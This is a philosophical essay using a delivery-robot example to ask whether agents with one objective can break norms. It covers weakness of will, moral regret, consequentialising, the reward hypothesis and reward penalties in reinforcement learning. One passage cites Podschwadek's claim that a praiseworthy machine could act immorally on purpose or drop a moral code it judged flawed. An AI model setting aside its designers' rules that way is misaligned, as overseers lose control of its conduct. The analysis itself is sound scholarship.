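All five use the same two dimensions, but only the constraint and the minimum levels sort routes into those that pass and those that don't. Even then, failing may not amount to breaking a norm. Suppose a woman decides to accept only jobs that pay at least 50,000 dollars, and then takes one for 48,000 because she likes the climate. Unless the minimum bound her in some way, for instance because she had promised her family not to earn less, it seems more accurate to say that she changed her mind than that she broke a norm.

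A second value is not necessary either, because someone can set a limit on a single quantity. Suppose no footpath is closed, but the council caps deliveries at ten per robot per day. As before, Route A breaks the rule despite having no shortfall, this time because it makes 12 deliveries, while Route C has the largest shortfall and breaks no rule. Both the limit and the shortfall are measured by counting parcels.

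The robot can exceed the cap without keeping a score for anything besides parcels, even if the cap was adopted for another purpose, such as keeping the streets quiet. Whether a rule has been broken doesn't depend on why it was adopted, and an inspector can establish that the robot exceeded the cap by counting parcels, without knowing what the cap is for. Someone might still object that the cap's purpose brings in a second value, and most sensible rules do serve some purpose beyond what they measure. The objection does show that the cap's authority has to come from somewhere other than the robot's objective of delivering parcels, which by itself would favour ignoring the cap.

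Some lines on a single scale, however, depend on the objective. In an example of Simon's, a man selling his house regards 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price and anything less as unsatisfactory. He can calculate such a line from the aim of getting as much money as possible. Suppose he must sell by tomorrow, when he is equally likely to be offered 12,000 or 18,000. Waiting is then worth 15,000 on average, so he should accept more than that today and refuse less. If he accepts 14,000, he falls short by 1,000 dollars in expectation, and the line only marks where the shortfall begins. If he had promised his sister, who owns half the house, not to sell today for less than 15,000, he would also have broken his word to her.

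## Conflict, regret and knowingly choosing the worse

The man selling his house might accept 14,000 dollars because he has miscalculated what waiting is worth. It is harder to see why he would accept it if he knows that waiting is worth 15,000 and money is all he wants from the sale. That would be *weakness of will*, or *akrasia*, which means freely doing one thing while believing that another available option would be better. Some philosophers think weakness of will requires an agent to have at least two values. If they are right, an agent with one objective can go wrong through ignorance or malfunction, but not through weakness of will.

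### The art of measurement

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates attacks the common opinion that people often know what is best but do something else because pleasure, pain or fear overcomes them. He first argues that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. He says people call some pleasures bad only because they lead to disease or poverty, which are painful, and call surgery and military service good only because relief or pleasure follows.

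"Good" and "pleasant" are then two names for the same thing, so Socrates swaps them. The common opinion that a man does what he knows to be bad because pleasure overcomes him becomes the claim that he does it because *the good* overcomes him. This good can't be large enough to outweigh the bad, or he would have made no mistake. So being overcome by pleasure means "getting the greater evil in exchange for the lesser good", and Socrates thinks nobody would knowingly accept that exchange.

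Plato's Socrates attributes the mistake to misjudging size. Pleasures, like objects, look larger when they are near. Someone practised at weighing would put near and distant pleasures on the same scales and choose the larger amount. People who give in to pleasure lack this art of measurement, so Socrates concludes that they suffer from ignorance. A dispatcher might likewise send the robot down route B because nine of its ten parcels go out before lunch, and the morning's deliveries look impressive. If she cares only about the day's deliveries, showing her the totals of 12 and 10 should correct her mistake.

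Aristotle thought that denying weakness of will contradicts the plain facts, and Plato seems eventually to have reached the same view. According to *Agency in Plato's Republic*, the *Republic*, a later dialogue, accepts that people can act against what they believe at the time to be best overall. But some modern philosophers have also denied weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* discusses R. M. Hare, who denied it because of his theory that value judgements have a special connection with action.

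### Whether weakness needs a second value

Pasnau (2021), in *Where Socratic Akrasia Meets the Platonic Good*, gives an example in which Socrates seems right that no one knowingly chooses the worse. A nurse about to draw your blood has two needles that work equally well, but one hurts and you would hardly feel the other. If the nurse asked which you preferred, you would suspect that you had misunderstood the question. Without some bizarre backstory, we can't make sense of someone choosing the painful needle.

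Being able to compare options on a common scale is not enough to produce this result. Everything Pasnau bought last year had a price, but he might still find shoes irresistible while knowing that groceries would be worth more to him. Shoes have an appeal of their own, which the comparison doesn't remove. The needles differ only in how much they hurt. So the argument needs values to be *homogeneous*, meaning that options differ in nothing that matters except the amount of one thing. (Richardson, in *Measurement, pleasure, and practical science in Plato's Protagoras*, denies that the dialogue relies even on a common scale.)

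David Wiggins and Martha Nussbaum reverse the argument, inferring that there must be several values because people evidently do act against their better judgement. To do so, people must still be attracted to the worse option after comparing it with the better one. If there were only one value, the better option would offer more of the very thing that made the worse one attractive, so nothing about the worse one would still attract them. Wiggins (1980), in *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire*, draws support from Aristotle, who called universal commensurability absurd and denied that knowledge and money have a common measure.

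In *Plato on Commensurability and Desire* (1984), a symposium with Rosalind Hursthouse, Nussbaum argues that someone who really believed in a single measure of value would be very unlike us, because the belief would change love, fear and grief as well as decisions. She thinks that ideas from ethics and social choice theory that look like harmless extensions of common sense could end human life as we know it if people lived by them rigorously.

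Pasnau's reading suggests a gap in the argument that weakness of will shows there are several values. Suppose pleasure really is the only good. A woman who accepts this in theory may still be tempted more by chocolate than by a conversation she would enjoy more, because pleasures come in different guises. Only someone who saw through the guises in every choice would be safe from weakness. So whether people can be weak isn't determined by how many values there are, or by how many they would say there are.

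The simplest kind of maximiser comes closer to Socrates' ideal than any person does. When the robot's program compares 12 with 10, it doesn't represent the parcels under any guise, and nothing about route B can tempt it. But this depends on how the program chooses, not just on its having one objective.

### Weakness with one value

Michael Stocker believes in plural values, but he rejects this argument for them. In a comment on Thomas Hurka's article *Monism and Rational Regret*, Stocker (1996) recalls arguing that weakness of will, and the regret that goes with it, do not require plural values. Even if pleasure is the only good, someone can judge one option best and be moved more by another. A hedonist may judge correctly that an early night would give her more pleasure than another episode, and still feel much more drawn to the episode.

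Tenenbaum (1999), in *The Judgment of a Weak Will*, grants that separating motivation from evaluation seems a plausible way to explain weakness of will. But this makes it hard to explain why the weak-willed person still acts freely. If her strongest desire moves her whatever she thinks of it, she begins to look like someone acting under a compulsion.

In the *Republic*, which divides the soul into parts, Leontius wants to look at some corpses, is disgusted with himself, and finally runs up to them, cursing his eyes. *Agency in Plato's Republic* argues that even the appetitive part can reason about means and ends and form its own idea of what is good. On this reading, giving in to appetite is more like losing an argument than being pushed. But the appetitive part then has a good of its own, so there is again a second value.

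Reinforcement learning provides a case without one. Cushman's *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013) describes two families of learning algorithm that may correspond to two systems in the human mind. One assigns a value to an action directly, from how well it has turned out in the past. The other works out the value from a causal model of the action's consequences. Cushman wants this contrast to replace the usual one between emotion and reason in moral psychology. A contributor to Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* similarly proposes describing choice in terms of reward and value instead of belief and desire.

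Suppose the delivery robot has both a habit system and a planning system, and each estimates how many parcels a route will deliver. The drawbridge on route A has been up for months, so the habit system values route A at 4 and route B at 10. The harbour office then announces that the bridge will stay down from now on. The planning system updates its model and correctly values route A at 12, but the habit system learns only from experience, so it still values route A at 4. If the habit system controls the wheels, the robot takes route B even though its planning system ranks route A higher.

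The mistake can also persist. Suppose the habit system moves its estimate for route A a tenth of the way towards each new result. The robot would have to take route A 14 times before the estimate rose above 10, but it never takes route A while habit is in control.

So there can be conflict inside an agent with one objective. Whether this counts as *weakness* depends on whether the planning system could have taken control. If it does so when the stakes are higher or there is more time to compute, the robot's failure resembles that of someone who could have gone to bed. If nothing could ever put it in control, the planning system is more like dead weight than judgement. People with addictions may be somewhere in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* describes impaired control as the inability to get oneself to meet sincerely held goals,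 such as cutting down.

Acting against one's own judgement is not the same as doing wrong. Pasnau mentions Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to return Jim to slavery but can't bring himself to do it. Huck fails by his own standard, and it is good that he does. The robot with the stale habit also fails by its own standard, and it happens to stay off the closed footpath. If there is a norm of reason against acting against one's own judgement, which Finlay would doubt, an agent with one objective can break it. But that norm is about how judgement and action fit together, and it doesn't turn the objective itself into a rule.

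### Regret after the right choice

A person who has chosen correctly may still regret what she gave up. Regret here means the feeling, not the shortfall that engineers call by the same name, which is zero after a correct choice. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams compared conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs. When someone discovers that two of her beliefs contradict each other and gives one up, she has no reason to miss it. But Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail, may be convinced that he acted for the best and still lie awake at night. His obligation to his daughter still exists even though it was outweighed. Philosophers call what is left over a moral *remainder* or *residue*.

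Many pluralists think that an agent with one value could have no such remainder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) asks how anyone could regret having chosen more of something rather than less of it. Johnson (1996) argues that if it is irrational to do less than the best, a person who regrets forgoing the second-best holiday regrets not having done something irrational. Johnson favours Stocker's solution, which is that if the two holidays offer different kinds of good, the one she gave up was better of its kind, and she can regret that. If they offer only different amounts of the same good, the larger amount includes everything the smaller one offered.

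Hurka (1996), replying to critics of his article, argues that a larger amount of a good does not always contain the smaller amount. Suppose you could give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another. You rightly choose the ten, but they don't include the first person's five, and you can reasonably wish that he had got them. The two people's pleasures are different *instances* of one kind of good. Hurka thinks the same is true of one person's pleasures at different times, or of pleasures that feel different, such as those of eating bagels and discussing philosophy.

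Hooker (1996), who finds Hurka's case conclusive, explains the contrast with *inclusion cases*. If you could give a friend either one pleasure or that pleasure plus another, and you gave her both, it would be silly to regret not giving her only the first.

The robot's routes can illustrate both kinds of case. Suppose a dispatcher sends it down route A, with 12 parcels, instead of route B, with ten. If route B's ten customers are all among route A's twelve, nobody loses out. If they are ten different people, she has made the right choice by number of parcels, but ten people are still waiting for theirs. Hurka holds that love for good things should be proportional to how good they are. On the numbers alone, her regret about the ten should then be five-sixths as strong as her satisfaction about the twelve, though Hooker reports that Hurka gives further reasons for keeping regret small.

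Route A delivers 12 parcels and has a shortfall of zero in both cases, so an agent that keeps only the totals can't tell whether anything has been lost. It would also have to keep track of who was left without a parcel.

Johnson asks why a believer in one value should care about that. The dispatcher might think the ten customers deserved their parcels as much as the twelve, but then she values justice as well as deliveries. Or some of them may be her friends, and then she also values friendship. Stocker goes further and thinks that regret about another person's loss already involves several values, because each person matters separately. He contrasts this with seeing the film *Fargo* at one cinema rather than another. The pleasure would be exactly the same, so nobody could sensibly regret missing it at the other cinema, even though that would have been a different instance.

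Hurka's best reply is that, before she decides, the dispatcher can want both groups of customers to get their parcels without thinking of the ten deliveries as a different kind of good from the twelve. It would be odd if wanting the ten delivered stopped making sense as soon as she chose the twelve. Hurka counts a theory as recognising one value if it gives a single, uniform explanation of why all good things are good, and he accuses Stocker of building plurality into the idea of regret.

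McIntyre (1996) doubts that such regret is fully rational. Suppose you read a novel by Edith Wharton, correctly expecting it to give you more pleasure than a volume of her stories would. You may still miss the experience of finishing a story in one sitting. If you value only pleasure, you can see the stories as better only by looking at part of what matters and ignoring the rest. Hurka answers that someone who values knowledge as well as pleasure is in the same position when she regrets knowledge she gave up for a greater pleasure. That seems right, so McIntyre's objection, if it works, also counts against regret under several values.

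Hurka's examples show that an agent who values only one kind of thing can still have something to regret, provided she cares about each instance and not only about the sum. But the dispatcher's regret doesn't show that she violated anything, because she chose correctly. Williams had in mind something stronger than regret. If the company had promised the ten customers delivery today, she would owe them an apology and perhaps a refund, and wishing they had their parcels would not be enough.

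This stronger remainder does not need two kinds of value either. Ruth Barcan Marcus observed in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that a single principle, such as "keep your promises", can produce a dilemma. If the company has promised the last place in the robot's hold to two customers, it will break a promise whatever it does. Only promises are at stake, and breaking only one is the best available result, so the shortfall is zero. The loss is still a violation because each promise was owed to someone.

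### Judging desires as well as weighing them

Charles Taylor thought that weighing options, however well, leaves out something essential to human agency. In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), he distinguishes *weak evaluation*, in which we set a desire aside because we want something else more, from *strong evaluation*, in which we reject it as base, cowardly or otherwise unworthy. Someone who wants both lunch and a swim may have to give up one because the pool closes at two. If it stayed open later, she could have both. A change of schedule wouldn't resolve the conflict for a soldier who wants to be brave but is tempted to run away, because he would despise himself for doing so.

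The delivery robot is a weak evaluator. It rejects route B because route A allows more deliveries, not because it finds route B contemptible. Adding a second program to inspect the robot's goals wouldn't change this if that program kept whichever goals led to more deliveries. A strong evaluator has to reject some goals as contemptible, even when pursuing them would bring better results.

In *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, Podschwadek (2017) similarly requires moral agents, human or artificial, to be able to form beliefs about their own beliefs and desires, and to act on those higher-order beliefs. A *praiseworthy* machine would follow moral rules because it endorsed them, not because its designers had left it no alternative, so it would have to be able to act immorally on purpose. He adds that such a machine might stop endorsing a moral code if it found the code incomplete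 or inconsistent. Builders who want machines that reliably follow rules may therefore not want praiseworthy ones.

It is less clear that rejecting an unworthy goal requires a second value. A machine could rule out certain goals before it compares anything, and then maximise a single quantity. Taylor would say that such a machine lacks any understanding of why those goals are unworthy. His contrast therefore counts against agents that only compare totals, but it doesn't show that a second total would help.

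### Sripada's argument from the reward function

In his 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada claims that no reinforcement learning agent can be morally responsible for what it does, meaning that it would never be appropriate to praise, blame or punish it. He thinks it plausible that humans are reinforcement learners too, though he regards this as an open empirical question, so his argument may also apply to us.

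In his toy example, an agent's reward function gives 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes. The agent learns a *value function*, which predicts the total reward that will follow each action. It may reach the grapes by accident, or head for them because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if it acts *knowingly*, with an accurate value function, and *competently*, without errors, it will go for the cheese every time. If we replace cheese with bad acts and grapes with good ones, we get an agent that can never knowingly and competently do good.

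The agent also can't escape this limitation by learning. Learning changes its value function and policy, but the reward function determines whether those changes are improvements, so nothing the agent learns can count as improving the reward function itself. Sripada allows that agents come to find new things rewarding. A child may become attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, because watching them involves spending time with her father and friends and seeing athletic skill. But this attachment grows from things she was already disposed to find rewarding, and she didn't choose those dispositions.

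Sripada concludes from these two points that an agent with a bad reward function is intuitively not responsible for its bad acts. He calls this view *RL incompatibilism*. He thinks his argument avoids the most controversial premises of other well-known arguments against responsibility. Peter van Inwagen's *Consequence Argument* assumes determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything we do. Galen Strawson's *Basic Argument* assumes that responsibility for an act requires responsibility for the preferences behind it.

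Sripada considers several ways in which a more sophisticated agent might escape his conclusion.

One objection is that a real agent may face millions of situations, and may deliberate, plan and control its impulses. Sripada replies that a larger world doesn't remove the constraint. Planning makes the agent better at getting cheese.

The agent could choose at random, taking the recommended action with probability x and another action otherwise. If the delivery robot takes route A with probability 0.9 and route B otherwise, its average drops from 12 parcels to 11.8, and it keeps off the footpath on some days, but only by chance. Sripada says that chance makes an agent less predictable without giving it any more control over its aims.

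An agent could use a higher-order reward function to choose among several others, but the higher-order function would then be the fixed one. For example, if it ranks the others by company profit, a robot can adopt a penalty for crossing a footpath only when adopting the penalty would raise profits.

An agent could have a reward function that rewards doing whatever morality requires, leaving the agent to work out what that is. Such an agent might start with the principle that it may deceive others for its own benefit, ask, as Kant recommended, whether it could rationally will this as a universal law, conclude that it could not, and give the principle up. But another agent might have a "devilish" reward function that rewards doing whatever its selfish interests require. It could follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion and still have no motive to act on it.

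Sripada also rejects an analogy with Bayesian learning. People with different initial opinions end up agreeing if they see enough evidence and didn't start out completely certain, so agents with different initial aims might likewise converge on the right ones. He replies that a Bayesian's opinions correspond to an agent's value function and policy, which the agent does revise. The agent's reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which those opinions count as better or worse, and evidence doesn't revise that standard either.

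These replies are good if the agent can acquire better aims only through its reward function. But the first half of the argument establishes less than it seems to, because any failure to maximise counts as a failure of competence. The robot with the stale habit takes route B even though its planning system has an accurate value for route A, and Sripada can only say that it is not acting competently. His claim is therefore compatible with weakness of will, as is the argument in the *Protagoras*, which Pasnau restricts to idealised agents. This does little to help anyone who wants to hold machines responsible, however, because an agent that could do good only by malfunctioning would hardly deserve praise for it.

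Ties are another exception. If two routes both deliver 12 parcels and only one crosses the footpath, the robot can knowingly and competently take either, because its reward function gives it no reason to prefer the lawful one.

It is more doubtful that this inability makes the agent innocent. A thief who loves money so much that honesty never tempts him may be as unable as Sripada's agent to choose honesty knowingly and competently, but most people would not regard this as an excuse. A locked door and a lack of interest can both make it certain that someone will stay in a room, but only the locked door would stop them if they wanted to leave. Sripada could answer that the thief, unlike his agent, might still come to care about honesty by thinking about it. He would then have to explain why an agent needs such influence over its own aims, which seems hard to do without something close to Strawson's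 premise that we must be responsible for our preferences.

### Several objectives and responsibility

The argument also applies to an agent with more than one objective. Suppose the robot scores parcels and crossings separately and combines the scores in a fixed way, such as a weighted sum, a limit or an order of priority. The combined ranking serves as the reward function, and the robot can't knowingly and competently act against it. If the designers leave two routes unranked relative to each other, the robot can take either, as in a tie. But it can't choose a route that is worse in every respect, and if it needs a reason to prefer one unranked route to another, Sripada can ask where that reason came from.

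An agent with several objectives can knowingly act against one of them without making a mistake. If the robot loses only one point for each crossing, route A is still the best route overall, and the robot takes it knowing that it will cross the footpath, which counts against the route in its own scoring. An agent that scores only parcels can't do this on a single trip, because route A is better than route B in the only respect it recognises. A person with many values can likewise knowingly betray one of them, but she still succeeds by her standard as a whole.

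Such agents could violate norms even if Sripada is right that they are never responsible. He calls his agent's acts bad but denies that anyone should blame it for them. Similarly, a man whose addiction has left him unable to stop drinking has still broken his promise to stay sober, even if he may deserve treatment rather than punishment. Like the courier with the outdated map, he has an excuse, though his is a lack of control rather than a lack of information.

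Someone could object that inability removes the duty as well as the blame, since people have no duty to do what they cannot do. This requirement of ability is separate from the error condition, which the footpath rule meets because the robot does break it. But the robot is unable to comply only in a weak sense. Its motors, map and battery would all let it take route B, and it doesn't do so only because route A scores higher. If that were enough to cancel a duty, the thief would have no duty to leave other people's money alone, and a rule would apply less to people who cared less about it.

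## Whether several objectives can be folded back into one reward

Any fixed way of combining several scores works like a single reward function, so designers could perhaps write every duty into one reward. The number of objectives would then only reflect how the designers wrote them down. An agent with ten separate values would always make the same choices as an agent with one suitably complicated value, so anyone who thinks that only the first can break norms would have to explain how the two differ.

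### Turning duties into consequences

Moral philosophers use a method called *consequentialising* to write duties into a single ranking of outcomes. Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) describes it as taking whatever a non-consequentialist theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right, and treating it as relevant to how good the act's outcome is. A theory that forbids lying, for example, becomes a theory on which an outcome is worse if it contains a lie. Someone who always picks the best outcome will then do what the original theory requires. Portmore argues that the method works for any plausible moral theory. James Dreier calls this claim the Extensional Equivalence Thesis, as quoted in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*.

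The ranking of outcomes often has to differ from person to person. Suppose a woman can prevent two murders only by committing one herself. If every murder makes the outcome worse by the same amount, she should commit the one murder, but many people think she must not. A consequentialiser can reply that, from her standpoint, an outcome in which she murders someone is worse than one in which two other people do. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, argues that whether a theory is centred on the agent in this way or neutral between agents matters more than whether it is consequentialist.

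Reward functions are already centred on one agent. The delivery robot loses points when it crosses the footpath but not when a competitor's robots do, so it has no reason to cross in order to stop two of them from crossing.

Duties that apply at each moment are harder to express as one reward. Suppose a loose wheel will make the robot swerve onto the path twice tomorrow unless a workshop fixes it today, and the robot can reach the workshop only by crossing the path once. With a penalty of p points per crossing, the robot loses p points if it goes and 2p if it doesn't, so a robot that minimizes its total penalty crosses today. A strict duty to keep off the path on every trip forbids this. A philosopher can make the ranking relative to times as well as agents, so that today's crossing counts as worse, today, than any number of crossings tomorrow. The ranking given by an ordinary sum of rewards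 does not change with the day in this way.

Even where the method works, we can't tell from the matching verdicts which theory explains them. Someone might rank the outcome with the lie lower only because she already thinks lying is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialising lists as one of the main objections that such counterpart theories are gimmicky. *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* goes further, arguing that restrictions centred on the agent don't fit any theory that grounds all reasons for action in value.

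Other critics deny that the method always works. In *Consequentialize This*, Campbell Brown (2011) precisely defines the consequentialist's commitment to maximising the good and argues that several kinds of moral theory can't meet that definition. He thinks consequentialism would have no content if they could.

Moral dilemmas provide a simple case. If an agent has finitely many options and a complete ranking of them, at least one option ranks highest, and a theory that requires her to maximise will permit it. But the company in the earlier example promised the last place in the robot's hold to two customers. If breaking either promise is wrong under a moral theory, both options are forbidden, and no ranking can reproduce that verdict.

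Duties that depend on the alternatives cause a different problem. Suppose the robot may stay in the depot during a storm, but if it goes out to a street expecting two parcels, it has to deliver both, since the second adds no risk. Delivering only one is then forbidden, but it is permitted if the street is expecting only one. So a ranking by number of parcels would have to place "one parcel" below staying in on some days and level with it on others.

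The consequentialiser can repair this by counting "one parcel, with another needlessly left behind" as a different outcome. But then the goodness of an outcome depends on what else the agent could have done, which is a feature of duties under Berker's distinction between the evaluative and the deontic. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that the method fails even for the standard alternatives to consequentialism, the ethics of Kant and Aristotle. The paper requires the resulting theory both to give the right verdicts and to be a substantive version of consequentialism, so its conclusion is less damaging to someone who only wants a reward that reproduces behaviour.

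### The axioms behind a single reward

Engineers have a similar claim in the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to find the exact conditions under which this is true.

They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of what the agent observes and does. Because the world is partly random, the preferences also have to cover lotteries, such as an even chance of one history or another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic theory of expected utility places four conditions on such preferences:

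- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them is better.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

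Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a number u for each history such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average u. Bowling and colleagues show that a reward then follows almost immediately. If the agent takes step t after history h, its reward is the resulting change in u:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the value of the whole day. This is probably the best argument for treating the number of objectives as bookkeeping, because the preferences can be about anything, including parcels, crossings, promises and insults all at once. A duty can also depend on the past, since the reward can penalise the third crossing of the day and no other.

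The drawback is that the agent may need to remember its entire history to work out its reward. Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences fit a reward of this kind if and only if they also meet a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Roughly, adding the same step t at the start of two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t. The value of a history then has a simple form:

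u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

For a robot that simply adds up its points, γ(t) is always 1. Delivering a parcel first thing in the morning is worth the same whatever happens later that day.

Some sensible goals may not meet the conditions. Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but not to find them incomparable. Abel and colleagues point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who writes a reward function therefore assumes that all the things the agent cares about can be compared. Options that Chang would call on a par would have to be ranked as better, worse or equal. That is a real loss for someone choosing between two careers, but it hardly matters for the footpath, because the council has no doubt that routes B and C are lawful and route A isn't.

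### How large the penalty has to be

We saw that a penalty of three points per crossing keeps the robot off the path. With a penalty of p points, route A scores 12 − p and route B still scores 10, so the robot takes route B whenever p exceeds 2.

Suppose the company finds a route E, which delivers 12 parcels with only a 1 per cent chance of a crossing. It scores 12 − 0.01p on average, so it beats route B whenever p is below 200. If a route delivers two more parcels than route B and has a probability q of one crossing, the penalty must exceed 2/q for the robot to prefer B. When q is 1 in 10,000, the penalty must exceed 20,000 points.

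Is there always a penalty that is large enough? Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, prove that there is, provided the environment is finite and the agent can behave ethically in it at all. They give the agent one reward for its own objective and a second for ethics. The second subtracts a point whenever the agent violates a norm and adds up to a point for each praiseworthy act. They call a policy ethical if it never violates a norm and collects as much praise as possible. The total reward is then:

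total = own reward + w × ethical reward

According to the theorem, there is a weight w on ethics for which every optimal policy is ethical and does as well on the agent's own objective as any ethical policy can. This is because a finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a maximum that an unethical one can gain on the agent's own objective and a minimum that it can lose on ethics. Any w greater than the maximum gain divided by the minimum loss is large enough.

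Their example is a small game in which an agent on its way to a destination finds rubbish blocking the path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit another agent, or take it to a bin. The ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin. Three policies are optimal for some weight:

| Policy | Own reward | Ethical reward | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
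| Throws the rubbish without regard for others | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set w to 7.1 and trained the agent with a standard method. The agent learned to use the bin, as the theorem predicts for any method that finds an optimal policy.

The result is impressive as engineering. *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) describes the aim as designing environments in which behaving ethically is in the agent's best interest. But Holmes's bad man would also behave ethically in such an environment. The theorem also assumes that an ethical policy exists, so it doesn't apply if roadworks divert every route across the footpath. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say they are disregarding moral dilemmas.

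Finding the right weight requires knowing the environment. A penalty of 201, chosen because of route E, would be too small if a route with 12 deliveries and a 0.5 per cent risk opened. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove more generally that some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments, but no single reward function that suits all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will work may therefore be unable to write the reward in advance.

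### Limits, priorities and consistency

A penalty can't always replace a limit, even when the designer knows everything about the environment. In the earlier example, the robot met a limit of 0.5 crossings a day on average by tossing a coin between routes A and B. With a penalty below 2 instead, it takes route A every day and breaks the limit. With a penalty above 2, it takes route B every day and gives up deliveries that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 2, both routes and every mixture of them score 10, so the coin toss is optimal, but so is taking route A every day.

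Skalse and Abate prove that if several actions are optimal in a situation under a Markov reward, any random mixture of them is optimal too. So no Markov reward can make a mixed policy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the only optimal one.

The limit also breaks the independence condition, so allowing the reward to depend on the whole history doesn't help either. Under the limit, route C is better than route A, because A makes one crossing and C makes none. Mixing A half and half with route B gives the coin toss with its 11 deliveries, which the limit allows. Mixing C with B in the same way gives an average of 8.5 deliveries and no crossings. The mixture containing A is therefore better, although A alone is worse than C. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, and add that goals with such limits can break continuity as well.

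Someone could defend the reward hypothesis by calling such a goal irrational. That defence is unnecessary if the council issues a permit for 100 actual crossings in 200 working days, because a reward that keeps track of past crossings can penalise the 101st. The problem arises only if the council limits an average over everything that might have happened. Engineers often set limits of this kind because they are convenient for training, but few human duties have that form.

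Strict priorities are closer to how people think about duties, but they violate continuity. If avoiding crossings comes first, the ranking is B, C, A. Continuity then requires some mixture of B and A to be exactly as good as C. But any chance of taking route A, even one in a million, adds expected crossings and puts the mixture below C. With no chance of A, the mixture is just route B, which ranks above C, so no mixture is exactly as good as C.

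The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no numerical score, whether an average or not, can represent a lexical ranking over a continuous range. Suppose that for every level of crossing risk between 0 and 1 there are two policies, one with ten deliveries and one with seven. The ranking puts lower risk above higher risk, and ten deliveries above seven when the risk is equal. If a score matched this ranking, there would be a gap between the scores of the two policies at each level of risk, and the gaps for different levels couldn't overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of risk. That is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

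This doesn't contradict the theorem about ethical weights, because an environment with finitely many deterministic policies has a smallest nonzero difference in risk, and a large enough weight can account for it. In a continuous range, differences in risk can be arbitrarily small, and every finite penalty is too small for some of them.

A third kind of goal fails only because the agent has no memory. One of the tasks in the 2021 paper by Abel and colleagues is to move around a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The difficulty shows up with just two junctions. Suppose the robot can pass each of them on the left or on the right, and has to use the same side at both, so that other road users know what to expect. If its reward depends only on the current step, the scores of the four possible trips satisfy this equation:

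left-left + right-right = left-right + right-left

The two lawful trips together add up the same four rewards as the two unlawful ones, one for each side at each junction, so the lawful trips can't both score higher than the unlawful ones. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly all of their settings, some of the sets had no such reward.

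A designer can solve the junction problem by letting the robot remember which side it chose first and penalising it for switching. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth condition, which only rewards without memory have to meet. The result therefore counts against a standard type of reward function, but hardly at all against the idea that one number is enough.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

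Very large penalties have odd effects too. In the earlier example, gusts of wind push the robot onto the path one day in 10,000 on route B and half as often on route C. Once the penalty exceeds 60,000, the robot prefers route C, as it did under strict priority. Above 140,000, even route C has a negative score, so the robot stays in the depot. If no finite penalty amounts to a strict priority, designers might make the prohibition absolute by setting an infinite penalty. Any option that carries some risk would then score minus infinity, so a one-in-a-million chance of crossing would score the same as a certainty.

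This is a known difficulty for absolutist moral theories, which forbid certain acts whatever good they would do. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raise it in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), as does Michael Huemer in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010). An absolute ban on killing doesn't specify how much risk of killing is acceptable. If it covers only acts that are certain to kill, it allows terrible risks, but if it covers every act that might kill, it forbids even driving a car.

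A risk threshold, the usual remedy for strict priorities, can fail here because small risks add up. Suppose the robot is allowed a risk of up to 1 per cent per day and runs a risk of 0.5 per cent. Each day's trip is permitted, but over 200 working days the chance of at least one crossing, which would break the rule, is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) nevertheless wants to build absolute prohibitions into AI systems, mainly for safety. If a system concludes that it would be best to kill millions of people, he thinks the system is far more likely to have faulty goals than to be right. He proposes giving each act an expected *deontic weight*, which measures how far the act is expected to uphold or violate the agent's duties. The system rounds this number to the nearest multiple of some unit, picks the acts with the highest rounded weight, and breaks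 ties by expected value.

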